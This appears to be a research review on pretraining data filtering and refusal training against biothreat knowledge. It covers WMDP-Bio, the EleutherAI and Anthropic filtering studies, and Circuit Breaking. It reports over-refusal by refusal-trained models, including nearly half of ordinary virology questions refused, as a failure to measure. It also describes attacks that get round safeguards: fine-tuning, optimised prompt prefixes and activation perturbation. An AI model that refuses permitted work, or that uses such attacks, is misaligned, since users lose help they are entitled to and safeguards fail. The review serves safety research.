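# Do language models trained without biothreat data still learn to refuse biothreat requests?

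## Filtering, safety training and how refusal is measured

Large language models learn most of what they know from huge collections of text. A small part of that text concerns dangerous pathogens, and a model that has learned it might help someone make a biological weapon. To reduce this risk, developers have tried teaching the finished model to refuse dangerous requests. They have also tried removing text on the dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it, which is called pretraining data filtering. In 2025, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published filtering experiments with the UK AI Security Institute, and the AI company Anthropic published its own. Both sets of experiments measured what filtered models know.

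Filtering and safety training may interfere with each other, because a filtered model must learn to refuse questions about a subject that was absent from its training data. Researchers disagree about whether the missing text makes refusal harder or easier to learn. To understand this disagreement, readers need to know how developers build a model, what a filter removes, and how to count refusals, since the most obvious count is a poor measure.

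### The order in which developers build a model

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. The model receives a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, the quantity that training pushes down is

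loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over every token in the passage. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, the EleutherAI study, ran this procedure over 550 billion tokens for each of their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters. The product of pretraining only continues text. Given a question, it may well add another question.

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means further training on a much smaller set of examples. In this case, the examples are conversations in which an assistant does what a user asks. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used 460,000 such examples to tune models with 1.8 billion parameters.

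Safety training usually follows, and changes how the model responds to harmful requests. The most common form is refusal training, in which developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. They mix in ordinary requests with ordinary answers, because a model that saw only refusals could do well in training by refusing everything. Some researchers skip the later stages. O'Brien and colleagues left out formal instruction tuning because their tests used single questions and did not require a fluent chatbot.

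Filtering is appealing because it acts on the first stage of training, whereas refusal training acts on the last and leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. Attackers can get at that knowledge with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the refusal) or by fine-tuning the refusal away.

### Filtering documents and filtering tokens

Suppose a developer wants a model with no medical knowledge, and the training corpus contains a long web page about an island ferry. One sentence on the page reads, "Storms kept the ferry in port, and the island's doctor treated two passengers for seasickness with ginger."

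Document filtering keeps or removes each document whole. If the filter flags a document, its harmless content is removed too. If the filter passes it, the model trains on everything in it, including any content the filter was meant to catch. O'Brien and colleagues used this method, looking for documents with two or more terms from a list of suspect biology words. The stricter version of their filter removed every such document, 8.42% of the pretraining corpus. They chose to err on the side of removing too much.

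Token filtering flags only the words "treated two passengers for seasickness with ginger" and leaves the rest of the page in use. It comes in two forms. With token removal, the developer replaces each flagged token with a blank placeholder and does not train the model to predict it. With loss masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but the flagged tokens drop out of the sum above:

loss = − Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), with mₜ = 0 for a flagged token and 1 otherwise.

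Loss masking keeps the sentence coherent, but Rathi and Radford point out that the model can still form some internal representation of the flagged words from reading them. Token removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

The choice between filtering documents and filtering tokens matters because text on a subject also appears in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford, who used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology, found that about 18% of the documents in their corpus counted as medical, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Removing the documents therefore also discarded a lot of useful text. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so a document filter would still let through plenty of medical text. Models can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic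 French from phrases scattered through English pages.

### What WMDP-Bio tests

Researchers can use *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) to check whether a filter worked without publishing questions on how to build a weapon. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, consists of four-way multiple-choice questions on biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning published, less dangerous biology that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of the dangerous kind. The topics include the history of bioweapons, methods for reconstructing viruses, and research that makes existing pathogens more transmissible. Random guessing scores 25%.

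Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge a malicious user would want, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the many steps a weapon requires. The two models they tested scored about the same on the public questions as on 122 questions they judged too sensitive to release, which is some evidence that the public set is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge.

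O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the test scores 46%, with no knowledge of biology. They therefore also reported results on a subset of 868 questions, which leaves out every item that other models could guess from the answer options alone.

WMDP-Bio can register refusals only under some scoring methods. Li and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most probable, so a model that would decline the question in conversation was still scored on an answer. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) let the model write a reply and first checked whether it was a refusal. Under that scoring, plain refusal training lowered one 14-billion-parameter model's score from 79.2% to 1.9%. A model guessing at random would score about 25%, so 1.9% indicates refusal and is little evidence of what the model still knows.

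### Two predictions

The older prediction is that a model must know about a hazard to recognise and refuse it. The researcher Jeff Wu made an early version of this argument about racism in *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). He argued that even if every racist document were removed from pretraining, a user could still ask for an essay defending a racist claim, and the response would depend on how well the model generalised from other essays and similar statements. Wu preferred to keep the text in, so that the model could learn about racism in pretraining and then learn how to behave in fine-tuning. He compared this to teaching a child about racism instead of sheltering them from it, though he called the analogy very imperfect. He also expected the case for fine-tuning over filtering to grow stronger as models improved.

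Wu thought the principle applied more broadly, but it applies only partly to biology. A filtered model can still write an essay defending a prejudice because that takes little specialist knowledge, whereas a laboratory protocol takes a lot. Lee and colleagues make an argument that fits biology better. They argue that hazardous and harmless virology share vocabulary, concepts and chains of cause and effect, so a model that has learned only to refuse will also refuse harmless questions. On this view, a model that knows enough to work out the answer can refuse according to that answer, and so turns away fewer harmless questions.

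Rathi and Radford predict the opposite, that a model can refuse a subject because the subject is unfamiliar to it. They argue that refusal training on a filtered model only requires it to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it has not, which is easy. In their comparison, a model trained without toxic documents has still seen nearly all the words of toxic text in other contexts, so unfamiliarity does little to help it recognise such text, whereas a model trained without medical text has hardly seen medical words at all. Their refusal experiment on medical questions favoured this view for token removal.

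Rathi and Radford accept that if a model refuses questions because they are unfamiliar, it will refuse questions about whatever the filter removed and cannot tell harmful questions from harmless ones within that domain. That is enough if the developer wants the whole domain refused. It is much less satisfactory for biology, where a cautious filter also removes harmless virology and the developer still wants the model to answer questions about vaccines.

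### The comparison that would decide between them

Testing the two predictions requires a filtered model and an unfiltered baseline, a matching model pretrained on the same kind of data with nothing removed. The experimenter gives both models the same refusal training and measures refusal in each before and after it. The experimenter needs the earlier measurement to tell what the training added, because a model may already refuse sometimes or may give muddled replies that a grader mistakes for refusals.

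The test questions should be held out, that is, absent from the training examples, so that a model cannot pass by memorising. They should come in three sets:

- hazardous requests from the removed domain;
- benign questions from the neighbouring science, such as how a flu vaccine works;
- unrelated requests, such as a recipe or a letter.

If a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it, the filtered model should refuse fewer of the held-out hazardous requests than the baseline, or refuse them only by also refusing more harmless questions about related science. If a model can refuse a request because the topic is unfamiliar, the filtered model should do at least as well as the baseline on hazardous requests, and its mistakes should be mostly refusals of harmless questions about topics the filter removed.

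Comparing a filtered model with its baseline takes more than one training run of each. When Lee and colleagues repeated plain refusal training three times on the same 14-billion-parameter model, their combined score for safety and usefulness averaged 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.35. Variation that large could easily hide a difference between the two models.

### Counting refusals

The refusal rate is the share of requests in a set that the model refuses. Researchers usually identify refusals by searching replies for stock phrases or by having another language model judge them. For multiple-choice questions, Lee and colleagues searched each reply for 16 phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "cannot provide". For free-form answers, they had another language model label each reply as correct, refused or incorrect. Rathi and Radford also used a language model as judge. Phrase-matching takes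 little compute, but it will miss a refusal in unusual words and will count an answer that opens with an apology as a refusal.

Over-refusal is the refusing of harmless requests, and the refusal rate on a benign set measures it. Refusal selectivity, a measure from Lee and colleagues, puts the two kinds of request together:

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions)

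The score equals 1 when the model refuses only hazardous questions, and 0 when it refuses benign ones just as often. For example, a hypothetical model could be tested on 100 requests of each kind.

| Requests (invented figures) | Refused out of 100 | Selectivity with this benign set |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 90 | – |
| Neighbouring science | 45 | 1 − 45/90 = 0.50 |
| Unrelated | 2 | 1 − 2/90 ≈ 0.98 |

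The model refuses almost half of the ordinary biology questions (second row), so it has learned something closer to "refuse if it sounds like virology" than to "refuse if it is dangerous". The first row alone suggests a well-behaved model, and the third row adds little because questions about pathogens are easy to tell from requests for recipes. A study that tested only hazardous and unrelated requests would report a selectivity of 0.98 and miss the refusals of ordinary biology questions.

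The invented figures are plausible. Lee and colleagues found that plain refusal training, with free-form answers, produced refusals to 94.7% of hazardous questions and 48.2% of ordinary virology questions, a selectivity of 0.49.

Selectivity can mislead too when reported alone. A model that refused 2 hazardous requests in 100 and 1 neighbouring request in 100 would also score 0.50 but be nearly useless as a safeguard. The score also depends on which questions count as neighbours. Lee and colleagues used the virology questions from MMLU, a broad exam for language models. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of their benign biology set for measuring knowledge because they overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. The same model would probably look more selective on O'Brien and colleagues' set than on the MMLU virology questions.

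### Refusing and being unable to answer

A filtered model can be harmless without refusing anything. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help someone make one even if it never refuses a request for instructions. An unfiltered model that has had refusal training normally declines the request but still has the knowledge. A refusal rate therefore does not measure what a model knows, and a WMDP-Bio score based on the most probable answer letter does not measure whether it would refuse.

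Before refusal training, Rathi and Radford's filtered models mostly gave bad answers to medical questions instead of refusing them. Some replies were repetitive, such as one on bone cysts that kept repeating the word "bacteria". Others were fluent but false, such as one that listed cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A count of refusals would include none of these replies. A useless reply may be good enough for a weapons question, but a worried person asking about dry lips would be better off with a refusal.

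Wrong answers can still be unsafe. Lee and colleagues tested a model after unlearning, a technique that tries to erase knowledge from a model that already has it. The model refused 0.4% of hazardous questions and answered 91.2% incorrectly, yet in 13.8% of its replies at least one of three judging models found usable detail such as procedures or quantities. That last figure may well be lower for a filtered model, which never learned the material.

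Filtering also stops protecting against misuse when the prompt supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biothreat questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it might if the model could search the web. In that situation, a filtered model has to recognise the request as dangerous and decline it, and filtering the pretraining data does not help it do either.

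## What the 2025 biothreat filtering experiments measured

The two filtering studies of August 2025 had different motivations. O'Brien and colleagues were concerned with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A developer cannot recall such a model or monitor its users after release, and earlier researchers had needed only a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, to undo the safeguards added after pretraining. (A step is one adjustment of the parameters, made after the model has processed a small batch of text.) The Anthropic study, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), was motivated by the company's policy of limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. It covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

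Both teams' results are relevant to refusal, although neither team tried to teach a model to refuse. A fair test of refusal needs a filtered model with clearly less biothreat knowledge than its baseline, and how much less it has depends on the filter.

### EleutherAI's blocklist and classifier

O'Brien and colleagues took the examples for their filter from the WMDP team, which had collected 24,453 scientific papers containing biothreat proxy knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The first collection includes the papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter probably appears somewhat more effective on WMDP-Bio than it would on a test of hazardous biology from another source.

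The first stage of the filter is a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, read 15,231 of the proxy papers and listed technical terms that seldom appear in ordinary text. The researchers prompted it to skip words that the COVID-19 pandemic had made common, such as "lockdown". In a second pass, the same model removed terms unrelated to biological risk. The researchers then kept only terms that were sufficiently typical of the proxy papers compared with general biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, and the filter flagged any document containing two or more of them as suspect.

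Many of the blocklist's terms are harmless. A random sample of 100 includes "inactivated vaccine", "memory b cells", "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly". The blocklist would flag a patient leaflet explaining that an inactivated vaccine leaves memory B cells behind, because the leaflet contains two blocked terms. On a labelled test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the proxy documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were proxy documents. That share would be lower on the real corpus, where proxy documents are much rarer.

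The second stage is a classifier, which rechecks the documents that the blocklist flags. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small model suited to sorting text into categories, on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, but most of the web is not, so the researchers had a language model rewrite the proxy papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles. They also added web documents that Llama had labelled. The classifier estimates the probability that each chunk of a document is proxy material, and the researchers removed a document if any chunk reached 0.0105, slightly more than 1%. Building the classifier and running both stages over all the training text took 0.83% as much computation as training one model.

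The researchers used these two stages to build two main filters. They applied each filter to 500 billion tokens of web text and then to a final 50 billion tokens that are richer in science.

| Filter | First 500 billion tokens | Final 50 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Blocklist alone, removing 9.36% |
| Weak | Blocklist alone, removing 8.42% of documents | Blocklist, then classifier, removing 4.96% |

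The weak filter is identical to the strong one for the first ten-elevenths of training. In the weak filter's final stage, the classifier restores about half of the flagged documents, which keeps the share of scientific text close to its original level.

The researchers also trained a model with a much looser filter, which used both stages throughout and set the classifier's cutoff at 0.5. That filter removed only 0.94% of the documents in the first 500 billion tokens. Of the documents the blocklist flagged, the classifier therefore rated roughly nine in ten as more likely harmless than not. If those ratings were right, most of what the strong filter removed was harmless biology and medicine related to the hazard. Developers would least want refusals on those subjects, yet they may be as unfamiliar as the hazard itself to a model trained without them.

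The blocklist also keeps documents that contain only one blocked term, so the filtered models were still trained on many of the blocked words, though less often and with less related text around them. Rathi and Radford's prediction depends on the removed domain's words being unfamiliar to the model. Blocklist-filtered models meet that condition less well than models trained with token removal, so they might not learn to refuse as easily.

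### How the team trained the models

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model from scratch with the same architecture and settings, on a total of 550 billion tokens each. The filtered corpora were smaller, so the filtered models trained on some text twice to reach that total. Because only the data differed, the researchers could attribute a difference in scores to the filter.

The first 500 billion tokens came from DCLM, a collection of about 410 million English web documents. Half of the final 50 billion came from more web pages, about 30% from academic text, and the remaining 20% or so from examples of tasks and questions with answers. These examples are why the models could answer exam questions without formal instruction tuning. They include 28.6 million documents from Flan, a collection of worked tasks that covers many multiple-choice formats. The training data thus contained many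 questions followed by answers, but the researchers did not train the models to decline questions.

The researchers stopped training the unfiltered baseline when it reached 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, and spent the rest of their budget on the filtered versions. The baseline ended at 52.79%, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a commercial model of similar size, scored 72.43%. All the pretraining ran under a $476,000 compute contract, and that cost probably explains why they released only one model for each filter setting. The study's error bars come from repeating attacks on a finished model, so they do not cover variation between models trained on the same filtered data.

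### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues looked for guessable questions in WMDP-Bio by showing three large language models the four answer options without the question. The models scored between 50% and 55%. All three picked the right option on 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. The cleaned multiple-choice subset consists of the other 868.

The unfiltered baseline scored 73.33% on the 405 guessable questions and 43.20% on the other 868, so its score on the full test overstates its knowledge. Filtering also lowered the score on the guessable questions, to 49.14% with the strong filter and 56.79% with the weak one, so spotting the plausible option evidently takes some biology knowledge too.

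For a second cleaned subset, the researchers did away with the choice between options. In this cloze format, the model receives only the question, and the experimenter computes how probable the model finds each of the four answers as a continuation:

score(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aᵢ | question, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

where a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the answer. Dividing by n keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The researchers dropped 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and kept 1,076.

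| Test (guessing scores 25%) | Unfiltered baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 868 cleaned multiple-choice questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |
| 1,076 cloze questions | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |

The same models' scores on the 868 questions vary by less than a percentage point between parts of the study, which is small compared with the differences here.

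Filtering cut the margin over guessing by about half on the cleaned multiple-choice subset and by much more on the cleaned cloze subset. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, the baseline scored 18.2 points above guessing, compared with 9.7 with the strong filter and 8.9 with the weak one. On the cloze questions, the baseline's margin of 11.3 points shrank to 1.8 with the weak filter and disappeared with the strong one.

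One explanation is that the filtered models still gain from seeing the options side by side, through test-taking habits that the filtering did not remove. O'Brien and colleagues favour something like this. They also checked whether filtering had merely made the models worse at multiple-choice exams. They fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 multiple-choice documents about other subjects, which they had first passed through the blocklist. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. So the filtered models do lack knowledge that the baseline has. Whether they know half as much as the baseline or almost nothing depends on which test format one trusts. The cloze format is probably more relevant to misuse, since a person asking for help does not supply four possible answers.

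Filtering did little harm to the models' other knowledge. The baseline scored 44.92% on MMLU, the strongly filtered model 43.21% and the weakly filtered one 44.82%. Averaged over MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense, the scores were 56.05%, 55.53% and 57.88%, in the same order. The weakly filtered model's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one reading test and may be noise. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the data did so little harm, and concluded that removing too little is a more common danger than removing too much.

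That conclusion applies better to general knowledge than to refusal. The experiments' benign biology questions came from high-school and college exams and included no virology. A filtered model could do well on high-school biology and still have lost much of its knowledge of ordinary virology, which an over-refusal test would focus on.

### Teaching the missing knowledge back

Filtering an open-weight model's training data would achieve little if someone could download the model and quickly teach it what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning on the WMDP proxy papers, which had also guided the filter and supplied the test questions. They fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, and averaged the results over four runs per model.

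Scores rose for all the models, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered ones still did noticeably worse on WMDP-Bio than the baseline. This meets their definition of tamper resistance, which is that a model's score after the fine-tuning remains below the baseline's. They do not claim or expect that filtering makes a model robust, by which they mean able to hold out against any amount of good data.

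The test was long for the field. Of ten earlier studies that tried to bring out dual-use biology knowledge by fine-tuning models of at least a billion parameters, the longest ran for 3,000 steps and most for fewer than 1,000. In the same experiment, safeguards added after pretraining held up much less well than filtering. Circuit Breaking, a safety-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text, lost its effect after a small amount of fine-tuning on the proxy papers. It also wore off quickly when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biothreats. Fine-tuning the filtered models on those articles did not change their scores.

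O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can easily run several thousand more. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to collect than proxies. They acknowledge that nobody has measured how the effort of collecting such data relates to what a model learns from it.

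The version that O'Brien and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, adds a related experiment. They fine-tuned on text the filter had removed, using the 80,000 documents from the final training stage that their classifier had rated most suspect. After 150 million tokens, this had raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the same quantity of proxy papers did, especially on the cloze questions. The researchers expect the difference to narrow for an attacker who had everything the filter removed, but they did not test that case.

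In a failed experiment relevant to anyone planning to fine-tune these models for refusal, O'Brien and colleagues tested their suspicion that teaching a model false biology might protect it better than leaving a gap in its knowledge. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write two false versions of the proxy papers, one plausible to a layperson and the other close to nonsense, and mixed them into the final stage of training. The false papers slightly slowed later relearning on the multiple-choice questions. On the other tests, they were more likely to raise the filtered models' scores than to lower them.

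Incorrect text should not teach correct facts, so the researchers guess that reading text about biology familiarised the models with its concepts, which helped them exploit shortcuts in the test. Refusal training also exposes a filtered model to text about hazardous biology, in the requests it learns to decline. The effect may well be negligible, because there is far less of this text and refusals convey no facts. An experimenter should still repeat the knowledge test after refusal training to check whether the model still lacks the filtered knowledge.

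### Anthropic's search for a classifier

Chen and colleagues scored every document in the corpus for harmfulness, with no blocklist stage, and removed those above a threshold, so most of their effort went into the scoring. They count six methods, which fall into five families.

| Method | How it scores a document |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled harmful and harmless text, rates the document |
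| Prompted classifier | A much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, applies a written set of rules on what counts as harmful |
| Holdout loss | The experimenter compares a model specialised in harmful text with an ordinary one; a document that the specialised model predicts much better counts as harmful |
| FastText | A very cheap statistical classifier looks at words and pairs of words |
| Named entities | A program measures how densely the document mentions names on a list of sensitive items |

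The team had no labelled documents to test these on, so they generated some. For harmful examples, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse answer questions from WMDP. For harmless ones, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. They then scored the methods by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) and recall R (the share of harmful documents that the method flags):

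F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, 0.96 out of a possible 1, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over an entire pretraining corpus, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier for the full scan. They compared three setups, using the fine-tuned classifier alone, with the prompted classifier as a second step, or alongside the list of names.

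The two-step filter, which included the winner of the synthetic test, did worst. Models pretrained on data it had filtered scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than models pretrained on unfiltered data. The list of names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing those names. Chen and colleagues chose the fine-tuned classifier alone.

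They offer two possible reasons for the failure. Real web documents may differ too much from a language model's tidy answers to exam questions for success on the synthetic set to carry over well. The boundary of harm may also be hard to put into written rules, whereas a classifier can learn it from labelled examples. The synthetic test was easy in any case, because its harmful half consisted of direct answers to hazardous questions, while a corpus contains hazardous facts scattered through reviews, theses and forum posts. EleutherAI's team had met the same problem in reverse, and rewrote papers as lectures and exams to try to deal with it.

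The episode shows that a classifier's F1 is a poor guide to how much the filtered model will know about biothreats. Unless researchers studying refusal test the model's knowledge directly, they may be comparing the refusals of two models that know the same things.

### From 33.7% to 30.8%

To measure the filter's effect, Chen and colleagues pretrained models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. They describe the models only as medium-sized.

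They summarised the results as the share of above-chance performance that survives the filter:

relative score = (filtered accuracy − 25%) ÷ (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

On multiple-choice questions from WMDP, the unfiltered model scored 33.7% ± 0.4 and the filtered model scored 30.8% ± 0.4, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. Guessing would score 25%, so the margin above guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The headline claim that filtering reduced harmful capability by a third is based on that margin.

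Within the error ranges, the reduction in the score above chance could be anywhere from about a quarter (from 33.3% to 31.2%) to about two-fifths (from 34.1% to 30.4%). The team also chose the filter and its threshold after seeing results on the same tests they reported, which could slightly exaggerate the reduction.

The small baseline margin is a bigger difficulty. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then

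accuracy = k + 0.25 × (1 − k), so k = (accuracy − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

This calculation is crude because it ignores partial knowledge and shortcuts, but it gives a sense of scale. Anthropic's unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in 100 without guessing, and its filtered model about 8. On the 868 cleaned questions, EleutherAI's unfiltered model could answer about 24 in 100 without guessing, and its filtered models 12 or 13. Anthropic's unfiltered model was therefore roughly level with EleutherAI's filtered ones. The comparison is loose because the two teams used different question sets, but Anthropic's unfiltered model also scored well below the 46% that choosing the longest answer earns on WMDP-Bio.

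Filtering cut a small margin by a third, which is good evidence that the filter removed something relevant but weak evidence about models that know a lot. The filtered and unfiltered models are also a poor starting point for studying refusal. If a model must know about a hazard to refuse requests about it well, a baseline that knows 12 answers in 100 may know too little to show the advantage. An experimenter who found equal refusal rates in the two models could not tell whether knowledge makes no difference or the models were too alike.

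The results on harmless tasks are more reassuring. At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in performance on general knowledge, natural science, mathematics, computer code or prose. When they filtered too aggressively, performance fell most on the natural-science questions, which cover chemistry and biology. One would expect this from the blocked terms in EleutherAI's list, because a careless filter first harms performance in the sciences closest to the hazard.

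### Where both studies stop short of refusal

Both teams built the expensive part of the comparison that would settle whether filtering helps or hinders refusal, namely the matched models.

| What the comparison needs | O'Brien and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered model and matched baseline | Yes | Yes |
| Hazardous questions | WMDP-Bio, as exam questions | WMDP, as exam questions |
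| Neighbouring benign questions | High-school and college biology | Chemistry and biology from MMLU |
| Unrelated questions | General knowledge, reading, common sense | General knowledge, mathematics, code, prose |
| Same refusal training for both | No | None reported |
| Refusal rate before and after | No | None reported |

Neither study reports a refusal rate for its biothreat-filtered models. Both recorded which of the given answers the model favoured, so their scoring could not have detected refusals.

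O'Brien and colleagues did not measure refusal because they skipped instruction tuning, and a model without it does not answer requests consistently enough for a refusal to stand out. They did grade replies for compliance in one side experiment, but on 1.7-billion-parameter models whose training data another team had filtered for toxic text. The ICLR version has the same knowledge results, and in it they again list the lack of instruction tuning and the reliance on multiple-choice questions as limitations. Chen and colleagues propose studying next whether the lost knowledge can be recovered through fine-tuning or the prompt, but do not mention refusal.

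Other researchers could run the missing experiment on EleutherAI's public models, which include the unfiltered baseline, the strong and weak filters, and a much looser filter that removed 0.94% of documents. They could give all of these models the same refusal training at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining them. O'Brien and colleagues published no test scores for the loosest filter, so the researchers would have to measure that model's knowledge first. They would also have to instruction-tune all the models before the refusal training. The tuning examples would have to exclude hazardous biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they passed their multiple-choice documents through the blocklist, because it could restore some of the knowledge that the filters had kept out.

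## Safety training applied to the biothreat-filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues gave some of their filtered models safety training with Circuit Breaking, which does not teach a model what to reply. They applied the method, and then a variant of it, to the unfiltered baseline, the weakly filtered model and the strongly filtered model. Including the three untreated models, they had nine models to compare.

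### How Circuit Breaking works

Each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes the list to the next layer. The EleutherAI models have 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. These lists contain all the information the model has extracted from the text so far.

Circuit Breaking needs a collection of harmful text and a collection of benign text. For each passage, the training procedure compares the activations h of the original model with the activations h′ of the model being trained. In simplified form, it pushes down

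loss = a × cos(h, h′) on harmful text + b × ‖h − h′‖ on benign text

where a and b are weights. The second term is the distance between the two lists, so lowering it keeps the processing of benign text as it was. The first term is the cosine of the angle between the lists. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the training aims for right angles.

An example with two activations instead of 4,096 shows why a right angle matters. Suppose the original activations for a harmful sentence are (3, 4), and a later layer detects the topic by multiplying them by 3 and 4 respectively and adding the results, which gives 3×3 + 4×4 = 25. If training moves the activations to (4, −3), the sum becomes 3×4 − 4×3 = 0, and the layer no longer detects the topic. O'Brien and colleagues describe the aim as erasing all the information that such sums could recover. They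 kept the model's original parameters fixed and trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters, at six layers spread through the network.

The variant adds latent adversarial training. At each training step, an optimiser searches for small changes to the model's activations that would make it produce the unwanted output, and the model then trains to behave well despite those changes. This is meant to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts leave hidden and train against them too. The two versions performed about equally overall, though the variant tended to resist some prompt-based attacks better.

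*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan et al., 2024) introduced Circuit Breaking on chat models such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. The benign collection included refusals so that the model would keep refusing. Leaving them out made the model more robust but reduced some of its general ability. In that setting, Circuit Breaking preserved refusals learned in earlier training, whereas the EleutherAI models had no learned refusals to preserve.

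### What Circuit Breaking added to filtering

The team tested the models with and without attacks. One attack, few-shot prompting, placed 16 questions with their correct answers ahead of the test question. Another used an automated search to find an opening string of characters that raised the model's scores on 32 practice questions. A third altered the model's activations at five layers instead of its prompt, using disturbances optimised on 32 practice questions to make the model answer correctly. Only someone who has the model's parameters can carry out this third attack.

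| Condition | Better defence on its own | Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, multiple choice | Circuit Breaking, slightly | About the same |
| No attack, cloze | Filtering, slightly | About the same |
| 16 worked examples in the prompt | Circuit Breaking | Clearly more resistant |
| Optimised opening string | Filtering, on average | About the same |
| Disturbed activations, multiple choice | Circuit Breaking with latent adversarial training | More resistant overall |
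| Disturbed activations, cloze | Filtering | More resistant overall |

The paper shows these comparisons in charts and gives no accuracy figures for Circuit Breaking in the text, so they are more useful for ranking than for estimating how large the gains were.

Filtering alone did worst on questions where a model could benefit from seeing the four options. Attacks that disturbed the filtered models' activations were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for answering multiple-choice tests. Circuit Breaking may help here because it damages the processing of the question itself, making such tricks of little use.

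Circuit Breaking affected the models' general abilities only slightly, about as little as filtering did. This bears on the dispute over whether a model must know a hazard to recognise it. Filtered models have read little about dangerous biology, yet a fairly short round of later training changed how they handled that subject without visibly damaging their other abilities. However, the general tests left out virology and medical genetics, so they would not show whether Circuit Breaking also disrupted the models' answers to ordinary questions about vaccines or inherited disease.

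### Answering with the source passage in the prompt

Filtered models can still use hazardous information that a prompt supplies. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues built a test from 1,000 abstracts of biothreat proxy papers. They gave each abstract to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and asked it to write a multiple-choice question that experts could answer unaided and that non-experts would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

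To address the flaws it had found in WMDP-Bio, the team instructed Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest, to put the correct answer under a specified letter, and not to refer to the paper in the question, so that the question would make sense on its own. Each model then took the test "closed-book", with only the question, and "open-book", with the abstract also in the prompt.

When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered baseline did well. Filtered models that had also undergone Circuit Breaking mostly failed to pick the correct answer even then. Filtering therefore limits what a model can recall, while Circuit Breaking interferes with its use of hazardous text from any source, including the prompt.

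How much the open-book weakness matters depends on what the model does with the passage. O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model that needs a search tool gives an attacker limited help, because the attacker could use the tool directly. That is a fair point about a chatbot that repeats what a page contains, but it is weaker for a model that can combine dozens of papers, plan experiments or troubleshoot a failed one, because those tasks are harder than finding the papers.

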